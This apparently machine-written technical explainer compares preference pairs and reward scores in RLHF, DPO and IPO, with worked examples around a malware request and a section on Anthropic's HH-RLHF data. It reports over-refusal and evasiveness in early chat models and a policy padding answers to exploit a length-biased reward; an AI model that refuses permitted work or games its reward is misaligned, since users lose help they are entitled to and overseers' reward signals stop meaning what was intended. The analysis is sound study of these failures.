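# Reward shaping and pairwise preference data: what each can express about tone, refusal and harmlessness

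## How preference pairs and reward scores train a language model

A chat model begins as a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus. This training produces fluency and knowledge but does not settle how the network should reply to someone who asks for medical advice, writes in despair, or wants working malware. Developers settle this in later training, known as fine-tuning. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate example conversations, and then optimise it against some measure of how good its replies are. That measure, the fine-tuning objective, strongly influences a chat model's tone, what it refuses and how harmless it is.

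Language models can be trained with rewards and preference pairs. A reward is a number assigned to a reply, and designers can combine several parts into it, such as a score for usefulness and a deduction for scolding. A preference pair is a prompt with two replies, one marked as better than the other. Many systems use both, because a standard way to obtain a reward is to fit one to a large set of pairs. However, pairs and scores contain different information.

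### One request, three replies

Suppose a user writes "give me a malware program in C++". Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, a paper from OpenAI, list this among the requests that a model should decline. Here are three plausible replies:

- Reply A is a short apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- Reply B declines too, but calls the request reprehensible.
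- Reply C is the program.

Pairwise comparisons record which reply is better, but not by how much. A rater can easily rank three replies to a request for malware by comparing them two at a time, with a brief apologetic refusal first, a scolding refusal second and working malware last. Scoring each reply also requires deciding how good it is. A simplified scoring rule from Mu and colleagues gives 7 to a short apology with a statement of inability, subtracts a point for each bad quality, such as judgmental language, and gives 1 to anything with disallowed content. The three replies therefore score 7, 6 and 1, which makes the scolding refusal a slightly flawed success. A stricter developer might score them 7, 2 and 1, making scolding almost as bad as supplying malware, but the pairwise rankings would stay the same. Winning a comparison also doesn't mean that a reply is acceptable, since a rater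 can prefer the tidier code when both replies contain working malware.

Reply A is what Mu and colleagues call a hard refusal: a brief apology and a statement that the model can't comply. A soft refusal also responds to the user's situation. When someone asks for methods of self-harm, for instance, their policy calls for an empathetic apology that acknowledges the person's emotional state and declines to give the methods. Over-refusal is refusing a request that the policy in force says the model should answer. A common test case is "How can I kill a Python process?", an ordinary programming question that contains a violent verb. Under Mu and colleagues' example policy, a model should classify hateful text for a user who asks but refuse to write new hateful text, so the same apology would be over-refusal in the first case and correct in the second.

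People's ratings of single replies often disagree with their choices between the same replies. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators rate replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare them in pairs, with "equal" as a permitted answer. The rankings derived from the ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons in 58% of 500 human comparisons and in 59.4% of about 42,000 comparisons by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo.

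Some of that mismatch is surely noise. A fourth human annotator agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit where just one side had answered "equal", and the inconsistent cases tended to involve replies of similar quality. The instructions were also general-purpose, and choosing between malware and a polite refusal is presumably easier. Still, part of the mismatch looked systematic. Annotators might rate the denser of two replies higher when scoring each on its own, then choose the more accurate one when comparing them side by side. The type of feedback also affected the finished system. When humans judged by comparison, a system built on rankings had an 11.2% win-rate gap over the base model, against 5.3% for a system built on ratings. When they judged by ratings, the ratings-based system led narrowly, 5% to 4%.

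### Fitting a score to pairs

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a reply. The policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over replies. A reward model, $r(x,y)$, is a network that assigns a single number to a reply $y$ given the prompt $x$. Developers often make one by giving the fine-tuned language model a final layer that outputs one value instead of a distribution over words.

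To fit that number to pairs, they need an assumption linking scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, use, the chance that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

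Equal scores make the choice a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. With $y_w$ for the preferred reply in a pair and $y_l$ for the other, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the dataset. A pair costs about 0.13 when the preferred reply leads by 2, 0.69 when the scores are level, and 2.13 when the preferred reply trails by 2. Training adjusts the network to bring the average cost down.

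One label therefore shows only which reply should score higher, but the size of the gap can be estimated from many labels. If 88 raters in 100 choose reply A over reply B, the best-fitting gap is about 2. This estimate comes from how often raters disagree, and it is only as good as the logistic assumption. The loss contains only score differences between replies to the same prompt, so it does not directly determine whether any reply is good in absolute terms, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*.

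Ratings lead to a different loss. For their rating-based reward model $f$, Bansal and colleagues rescaled each rating to a number $a'$ between 0 and 1 and minimised $(\sigma(f(x,y)) - a')^2$. This loss treats each reply separately and pulls its score towards a value set by its rating. For the pairwise model they discarded every "equal" verdict, since the Bradley–Terry loss, as they set it up, could not use ties. This removes judgements that two styles of refusal are equally fine, which may matter quite a lot for tone.

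### Training the policy against the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the fitted score to change the policy. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of replies $y$ that the current policy generates for prompts $x$ drawn from the training prompts $\mathcal{D}$. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the model before this stage of training, usually straight after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over replies that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves probability onto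 replies that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that shift.

The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those in its training data. Zhao gives length as an example. Raters often prefer detailed answers to terse ones because the terse ones omit something important, so the reward model learns to treat length as a predictor of preference, and a strongly optimised policy then pads its answers. The penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring reply.

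Developers can't differentiate this objective directly, because generating text involves discrete choices of words. They typically use a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples replies, scores them and adjusts the policy in small steps. The reward $r$ doesn't have to come from preference pairs. Designers can add a term to $r$, cap it or replace it without changing the rest of the procedure.

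### Removing the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same objective and ends with a loss on the policy alone. The derivation is short. Fix one prompt and look for the best distribution over replies. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each reply, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the total at one, and set the result to zero:

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

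Here $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every reply. So the log-ratio must equal $r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and exponentiating gives the optimal policy:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y')}{\beta}\right).$$

The formula divides each reply's reward by $\beta$, takes the exponential, multiplies the result by the reply's probability under the reference model, and rescales the products so that they sum to one. Some invented numbers for the malware request show the effect of $\beta$, assuming that the three replies are the only possible ones.

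| Reply | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 5 | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brief refusal | 20% | 2 | 28% | 60% | 83% |
| B, scolding refusal | 30% | 1 | 34% | 33% | 17% |
| C, malware | 50% | −1 | 38% | 7% | 0.5% |

When the penalty for moving away from the reference model is large, the malware reply remains the most likely of the three, even though it has the lowest reward. The reward ranks the replies correctly, but the reference model's probabilities outweigh that ranking.

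The formula is hard to use as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every reply that the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels. The table bears this out: at $\beta = 1$, reply A rose from 20% to about 60% and reply B from 30% to about 33%, and $\log(60/20) - \log(33/30)$ comes to 1, which is the reward gap between them. Now substitute the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the optimal one:

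$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ measures how much more strongly the policy favours the preferred reply over the other, compared with the reference model. Each training step pushes the log-probability of the preferred reply up and that of the other down, and pushes hardest on pairs the policy still ranks the wrong way round. This method has no separate reward model and does not need to sample replies during training.

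In theory, this loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to some policy's log-ratios. The practical difference is that RLHF keeps the reward as a separate object, so a designer can add terms to it. In plain DPO the reward exists only as a ratio of probabilities inside the policy, so the designer has to influence tone through the choice of pairs, or else through the reference model or $\beta$.

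### Two senses of reward shaping

Reward shaping, the practice of adding terms to a reward, is old in reinforcement learning. It was originally meant to speed up learning by rewarding progress along the way, but it can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's toy version, each step has a reward of −1, and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward is therefore worth 2 and a step back −1, so the agent collects more reward by going forward and back forever than by reaching the goal.

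Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Assign every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough estimate of how promising it is, and pay the agent the change in potential when it moves from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. With no discount, a loop back to the starting state earns exactly nothing from $F$, and the bicycle has no reason to circle. Every policy that is optimal with the extra term is optimal without it, and the reverse. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, apart from rescaling the reward, this form is necessary: any other addition may change the best policy unless one assumes more about the environment. In the strict sense, then, reward shaping alters how an agent learns and leaves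 the best behaviour alone.

That is of little use for changing a chat model's tone. If the model gets one score for a whole reply, the only states are the prompt and the finished conversation. The potential term then depends only on the prompt and is the same for every reply, so it can't favor a plain refusal over a scolding one. From here on, "reward shaping" has its broad sense of designing, transforming or combining reward terms to change the optimum. Mu and colleagues, for example, add a weighted sum of rule-based scores to an ordinary helpfulness reward.

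Deliberately changing the optimum can have side effects. For example, a penalty based only on tone can make a model politer but slightly more dangerous. In the earlier table's imaginary model, with $\beta = 1$, subtracting 2 from the reward of any reply that scolds lowers the probability of the scolding refusal from 33% to 6% and raises that of the brief refusal from 60% to 83%. It also raises the probability of malware from 7% to 10%, because the optimum divides the freed probability among the remaining replies in proportion to the probabilities they already had.

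### Representable, identifiable, reached

The right fix for a fine-tuned model that scolds or over-refuses depends on the cause. A goal is *representable* if the desired behaviour is optimal under some setting of the objective. If most raters prefer reply A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no single score per reply can reproduce those majorities, however many labels are collected.

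A goal is *identifiable* if the data determine which setting represents it. In one early run, Mu and colleagues' human comparison data had too few low-ranked refusals of harmless requests, and the resulting model refused every harmless request in their evaluation. A reward model could easily have scored those refusals low, but it had too few examples to learn to do so. Combining different kinds of data can remove ambiguity about the reward, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) offers a general framework for when it does.

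Finally, a goal is *reached* if training achieves it. Rafailov and colleagues compared PPO and DPO, which optimise the same objective, in a test on film reviews where a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. PPO earned less reward than DPO for the same amount of drift from the reference model, even though PPO had direct access to the true reward.

Some failures can be explained in more than one way. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer the answer "No" to the answer "Never" on a single prompt. At the worst point in training, averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" had fallen from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely. The loss can still go down when this happens, because it depends only on the gap between the two answers, which widens as long as "Never" falls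 faster than "No". This could be called a failure to reach the goal, since nobody wanted "Yes", or it could equally be blamed on the data, since a pair made of "No" and "Never" contains no information about "Yes".

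## What preference pairs leave undetermined in a four-reply example

Preference pairs can leave open more than the replies missing from the data, as an example small enough to solve exactly shows. Suppose a user again requests a malware program, and the model has only four possible replies: the malware, a refusal that scolds the user, a bare refusal, and a "helpful refusal" that also offers something safe, such as an explanation of how antivirus software works. The reference model gives each reply a probability of one quarter, and $\beta$ is 1.

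| Reply | Reward | Exponential of reward | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Scolding refusal | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| Helpful refusal | 2 | 7.39 | 0.58 |

Because the reference model is uniform, each optimal probability is just the exponential of the reward divided by the column's total, 12.76.

### Where pairs lose nothing

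Suppose raters choose between replies exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from these rewards. Then 73% prefer the helpful refusal to the bare one, 82% prefer it to the scolding one and 88% prefer it to the malware. Suppose also that a developer has enough labels to know the percentages for all six possible pairs exactly.

DPO fits a gap $f$ to each pair. With a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, this gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's two probabilities. If a fraction $p$ of raters choose the first reply, the average loss on the pair is

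$$-p\log\sigma(f) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-f),$$

and its slope is $\sigma(f) - p$. The loss is therefore lowest when $f = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, the log-odds of the preference. For the helpful and bare refusals that is $\log(0.731/0.269) = 1$, which is the difference between their rewards, so the policy should make the helpful refusal 2.72 times as likely as the bare one. Three ratios like this, plus the requirement that probabilities sum to one, determine all four probabilities, and they come out as 0.08, 0.13, 0.21 and 0.58 again.

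This is the strongest case for preference pairs, because training on them produced the same policy that the reward would have, without anyone writing the reward down. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, if the reward network can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the optimal policy.

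The result depends on the six percentages being consistent with one another. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition. For any three replies, the log-odds of the first over the second, the second over the third and the third over the first must add up to zero. Majorities that run in a circle break this rule, but percentages can also break it when the majorities agree on an order. Suppose 73% prefer the helpful refusal to the bare one and 62% prefer the bare one to the scolding one. Bradley–Terry then requires 82% to prefer the helpful refusal to the scolding one. If 95% do, no set of scores reproduces all three figures, and the best fit, with equal numbers of labels for each pair, is 79%, 68% and 89%. Neither a bigger network nor a separate reward model can fix this, because both still have to give each reply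 a single number.

### A constant that no comparison can detect

Adding 5 to every reward gives the malware a score of 5 and the helpful refusal a score of 7. All six pairwise differences stay the same, so raters would make the same choices. The optimal policy also stays the same, because every exponential and their total grow by the same factor, about 148.

The constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Zhao proves that adding any function $c(x)$ of the prompt to a reward leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged. For example, $c(x)$ could be 5 for the malware request and −3 for a request for a poem. The worst reply to one prompt might then have a higher raw score than the best reply to another. Zhao therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, rather than treating its raw scores as absolute measures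 of quality.

None of this matters for a single reward or a weighted sum. If a helpfulness score contains an unknown constant $c_h(x)$ and a safety score contains $c_s(x)$, then helpfulness plus $w$ times safety contains $c_h(x) + w\,c_s(x)$, which is again the same for every reply to the prompt.

Multiplying scores is different, because adding a constant to one of them can change which reply has the highest reward. Suppose the four replies, in the table's order, have helpfulness scores of 3, 0.5, 1 and 2 and safety scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1. The products are 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, exactly the rewards in the table. If we add 5 to every safety score, which no comparison of two replies for safety could reveal, the products become 15, 3, 6 and 12. Malware now has the highest reward, and its optimal probability rises from 0.08 to 0.95. So a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety, like the one OpenAI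 used for GPT-5, needs a safety score with a meaningful zero.

Thresholds and constraints have the same problem. Under the original rewards, only the helpful refusal meets a threshold of 1.5, but all four replies meet it if 5 is added to every reward. A cap on average harm, as in Safe RLHF, has no definite meaning until someone decides what level of harm counts as zero.

The missing information is small, at least in this example. If a rater judged the bare refusal to be barely acceptable, that would fix the constant for that prompt, and the pairs would determine the rest. In real reward models, one set of weights produces all the scores, so each prompt doesn't get its own arbitrary constant. The resulting levels may be sensible, but the pairwise loss would be just as low if they weren't.

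### When the better reply always wins

Pairs show how strong a preference is only through disagreement among raters. If everyone prefers the helpful refusal to the malware, $p$ is 1 and the log-odds are infinite. The loss on the pair falls to 0.007 at a reward gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, but it never reaches zero, so a wider gap always fits slightly better.

If all six pairs have unanimous winners, the best-fitting policy approaches a probability of 1 on the helpful refusal. It would do the same if the rewards were 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.01. The penalty for leaving the reference model also has effectively no influence, whatever its coefficient $\beta$. DPO's target log-ratio gap is the reward gap divided by $\beta$, and an infinite reward gap remains infinite after that division.

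Unanimous agreement among raters shows how easy a difference is to see, not how much it matters. Every rater might notice a spelling mistake in one of two refusals, but fewer might agree about whether a refusal is condescending, even if condescension does far more damage to the product.

Labels can also be unanimous even when raters disagree. If 88% of raters prefer the helpful refusal to the malware, ten independent labels will all favour it about 28% of the time. If each pair has only one label, the labels are always unanimous. Since 38% of raters disagree with the majority about the bare and scolding refusals, a single label would often send the gap between them to infinity in the wrong direction. In real training, the gaps stay finite because a network shares weights across many prompts and developers stop after a limited number of steps, but the size of the gaps then depends partly on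 how long training lasted.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) as a remedy. IPO replaces the reward with the probability of winning a comparison. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give the objective as

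$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big],$$

where $\mu$ is a fixed distribution that supplies the opponents and $\tau$ has the role that $\beta$ had before. The optimum has the familiar form, with the average win rate in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}[p(y\succ y')]}{\tau}\right).$$

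A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so two replies' log-ratios can never differ by more than $1/\tau$, even when raters are unanimous. If the opponents are the four replies in equal proportion, and a reply's match against itself counts as half a win, unanimous raters produce win rates of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, in the table's order. At $\tau = 0.25$ the optimal probabilities are then 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64, compared with 0.10, 0.15, 0.23 and 0.52 for the original Bradley–Terry raters.

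IPO doesn't recover the lost strengths, though. With unanimous raters, each reply ends up $e$ times as likely as the one below it, although the true reward steps were 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The loss makes the reason plain. In the form that *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives, it is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}.$$

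With $\beta = 0.25$, every pair has a target gap of 2, whether it compares a helpful refusal with malware or with a slightly plainer refusal. The six targets can't all hold at once. The least-squares compromise is a gap of 1 between neighbours in the ranking, 2 between replies two places apart, and 3 between the top and the bottom. These gaps depend on the order of the replies, not on how good each one is.

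Azar and colleagues supported the bounded target with a synthetic bandit experiment, a toy problem with a handful of options and no text. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), DPO was prone to overfitting there and IPO could avoid it. This result supports the mathematics but doesn't show much about chat models. IPO also leaves other problems unsolved. Razin and colleagues found that the probability of the preferred answer could fall during IPO training, much as it did with DPO.

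### Replies that nobody compared

Suppose the dataset contains only comparisons between the bare and helpful refusals, perhaps because developers removed unsafe replies before asking raters to choose. Raters prefer the helpful refusal 73% of the time. The policy then only has to make the helpful refusal about 2.7 times as likely as the bare one.

The optimal policy does this with probabilities of 0.58 and 0.21. A policy that gives the malware 0.9, the helpful refusal 0.073, the bare refusal 0.027 and the scolding refusal almost nothing does it equally well. Both have an average loss of 0.58 on the pair, the lowest possible. On the true objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, the optimal policy scores 1.16 and the malware-heavy one scores −0.83. The untrained reference model scores 0.88, so a policy can fit the data perfectly and still be much worse than the untrained model.

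That is a worst case. If the policy had one independent adjustable number per reply, gradient descent on this pair would raise the helpful refusal's number and lower the bare refusal's by the same amount. The malware's probability would fall only from 0.25 to 0.235, so a developer who hoped to make the model safer would have achieved almost nothing. A real network shares its weights between replies, so how the malware's probability changes during DPO training depends on how those weights interact.

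A separate reward model would have no better data for avoiding this problem, because its training comparisons don't include malware either. A reward model that gave the malware 4.5, the bare refusal 1, the helpful refusal 2 and the scolding refusal a very low score would fit the comparisons perfectly. Its optimal policy would give the malware a probability of 0.9, just like the bad DPO solution. Azar and colleagues describe two approximations that RLHF relies on, one of which is that a reward model fitted to one set of replies will generalise to the replies that the policy later generates.

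RLHF and DPO still differ in practice. During RLHF the policy generates replies and the reward model scores them, so a malware reply gets a score that developers can inspect. They can then send the reply to raters or add a rule that penalises it. The KL penalty also covers whatever the policy generates, whereas DPO constrains only the replies in its pairs. If the reward model gave every uncompared reply 1.5, midway between the scores of the two refusals, the optimal policy would again leave the malware at 0.235. The malware reaches 0.9 only if the reward model makes a large error that raises the malware's relative score. The bad DPO policy requires no such error, because it already minimises the loss.

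DPO can get some of the same protection from fresh pairs. Online DPO samples replies from the current policy during training and has raters compare them. At a malware probability of 0.9, about 18% of sampled pairs would pair malware with a refusal, and the raters' choices would start to lower that probability. Much of the advantage that people attribute to reward models may come from fresh sampling.

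### When a network cannot represent its target

Shi and colleagues study what happens when the networks can't represent every score or policy, as they could in the example so far. They assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that pairs come from the reference model in unlimited supply. Every reply that the reference model can produce eventually appears, so the problem of the missing malware comparison doesn't arise. They measure a policy by its true expected reward minus the KL penalty.

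| | Policy network can represent the optimum | Policy network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward network can represent the true reward** | RLHF and DPO tie at the optimum | RLHF is at least as good, sometimes better |
| **Reward network cannot** | DPO is at least as good, sometimes better | Either can be better; they tie if both networks can express the same set of rewards |

A three-reply example in the paper's proofs shows where the asymmetry comes from. Two good replies each have a reward of 1, a bad one has a reward of 0, and the reference model is uniform. The policy network is limited so that the bad reply's score always lies exactly midway between the scores of the two good ones. Given the correct reward, RLHF can work within this limit by making one good reply very likely and the other two replies unlikely. DPO instead fits the preference pairs. Raters are split evenly between the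 good replies, which pulls their scores together and forces the bad reply's score to the same value. DPO therefore returns the uniform policy and produces the bad reply a third of the time, regardless of the size of the reward or $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the uniform policy has a value of 0.67, compared with about 0.89 for the policy that RLHF finds.

If the reward network has the same limitation instead and the policy network is unrestricted, the outcome reverses. The reward model now gives all three replies the same score, so RLHF has nothing to optimise and returns the reference model. DPO recovers the true optimum, which is worth 0.96. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the case where the policy network is limited, and also finds that this can keep DPO's implied reward from matching the reward that produced the preferences.

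Which network is more likely to fall short? Shi and colleagues think that the policy has the harder job. A reward model scores finished replies. A policy writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its probability for an opening has to reflect everything that could follow. Say that the bare and helpful refusals both begin "I'm sorry" and the other two replies don't. The right score for that opening is

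$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big] = \log\frac{e^{1}+e^{2}}{2} \approx 1.62,$$

where the average runs over the reference model's ways of continuing. This number mixes the rewards of the two refusals with the habits of the reference model, and a DPO policy has to get such mixtures right at every token. It is a good argument for networks of equal size. But developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, which pushes the other way.

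The same mixing can raise the amount of data that DPO needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token replies, in which each token has $d$ numerical features and the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of them. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward learner that limits how many features it uses can reduce the average squared error in reward gaps to the order of $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, DPO would need about 14 times as many pairs for the same error. This is because the score that DPO must learn for the first token also includes the value of what comes next, which can depend on all the features.

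This gap appears only if scores are linear in known features and the learner already knows the right weights for the second token. The theorems don't directly extend to replies of three or more tokens. The lower bound for DPO applies only once $n$ is at least of the order of $d^2$, or about a million pairs in this example. In that range, the guarantee for a computationally efficient reward learner, of the order of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, is weaker than DPO's rate. The proof therefore separates the methods only for the version of the reward learner that restricts the number of features outright. Shi and colleagues also cite a measurement in which 4.2% to 7.5% of a reward model's features sufficed. With 1,000 features, that would reduce the factor of 14 to two or three.

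Their small-scale experiments fit the theory. They used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, with prompts and pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, and treated an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers, and worse when they instead trained only the last block and output layer of the reward model. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, an explicit reward model learned the preferences more accurately than DPO's implied reward, and its lead was larger with fewer pairs.

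Shi and colleagues also count the film-review test as support for the theory, and attribute DPO's advantage over PPO in that test to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO did worse than DPO even with the true reward. The theory assumes perfect optimisation, so it doesn't cover such failures.

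## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data fitted with one score

In the examples so far, every rater judged replies by the same standard, but real datasets often combine several. The best-known case is HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"), Anthropic's public set of preference pairs from 2022. Its raters worked under two instructions that often favour opposite replies, and Anthropic's researchers fitted one score to all the raters' choices. Developers still use the data. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, counted over 28,000 downloads a month and more than 500 public reward models trained on the set.

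### Two instructions, one reward model

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters. At each turn they picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from it. For the helpfulness set, they asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness set, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful reply. In these pairs, the reward model learned to score the other reply higher.

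Bai and colleagues left "helpful" and "harmful" mostly undefined and let crowdworkers use their own judgement. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. The interface recorded how strongly a crowdworker preferred one reply, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences, and they gave every remaining pair equal weight.

The first round produced about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added about 74,000 for helpfulness and only 2,000 for harmlessness. One reward model learned from both sets, but its input did not include which instruction the labeller had followed. Its score became the reward for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues remarked that there was no good reason to use the score unchanged. They thought a heavier penalty for bad behaviour might improve the worst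 replies but did not test this.

### Below chance on the other set

Bai and colleagues measured the conflict between the two instructions by training reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness pairs from 0 to 100% in steps of 10%. They then tested each model on new pairs from both sets. Models trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other.

Guessing gets 50% of pairs right, so a model that does much worse has learned something relevant but tends to rank the replies in the opposite order from the labels. A model trained only on helpfulness gives a high score to whichever reply does what the user asked. When the user has asked for help with a robbery, the harmlessness label marks that reply as worse.

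Models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data learned both standards fairly well, and large models were much less sensitive to the exact proportions. When the researchers raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a large model may first identify the type of request and then apply the matching standard. Adding a third set of pairs, about the quality of summaries, did not worsen the performance of large models, so the difficulty probably came from the conflict between labels rather than from mixing tasks.

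A reward model that handled both sets still didn't guarantee a sensible chat model. Many of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They would recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure, for example. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably gets a very good score on a red-teaming prompt, and a policy only has to recognise harmful requests to produce it, which is easier than learning to be helpful.

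The collection method made this worse. Red-teaming crowdworkers always continued from the more harmful reply, so their conversations deteriorated, and after the first turn the data contained few good replies to harmful requests. The model could learn from these pairs what to avoid, but not what an excellent refusal looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted a model closer to a "hostage negotiator", which would explain why the request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the user out of it. One score per reply could rank such replies above other refusals, but the data contained too few comparisons for the model to learn this.

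The researchers partly fixed the evasiveness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. The mixing experiment instead changed the pairs used to train the reward model. The share of helpfulness prompts controlled how readily the model engaged with sensitive topics, from avoiding them almost entirely to nearly always engaging. Better refusals required new data, and the researchers planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply to a harmful request instead of the worst. An early attempt had gone badly because crowdworkers found it confusing to provoke harmful behaviour and pick the least harmful reply at the same time.

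### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova used the same data in 2026 with much smaller models. They trained each of three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, another family of small open models, on the helpfulness pairs, on the harmlessness pairs or on both. With three random seeds for each combination, they had 54 reward models. They tested each one on 25 tasks from public benchmarks, in which it had to score the correct reply above one or more wrong ones.

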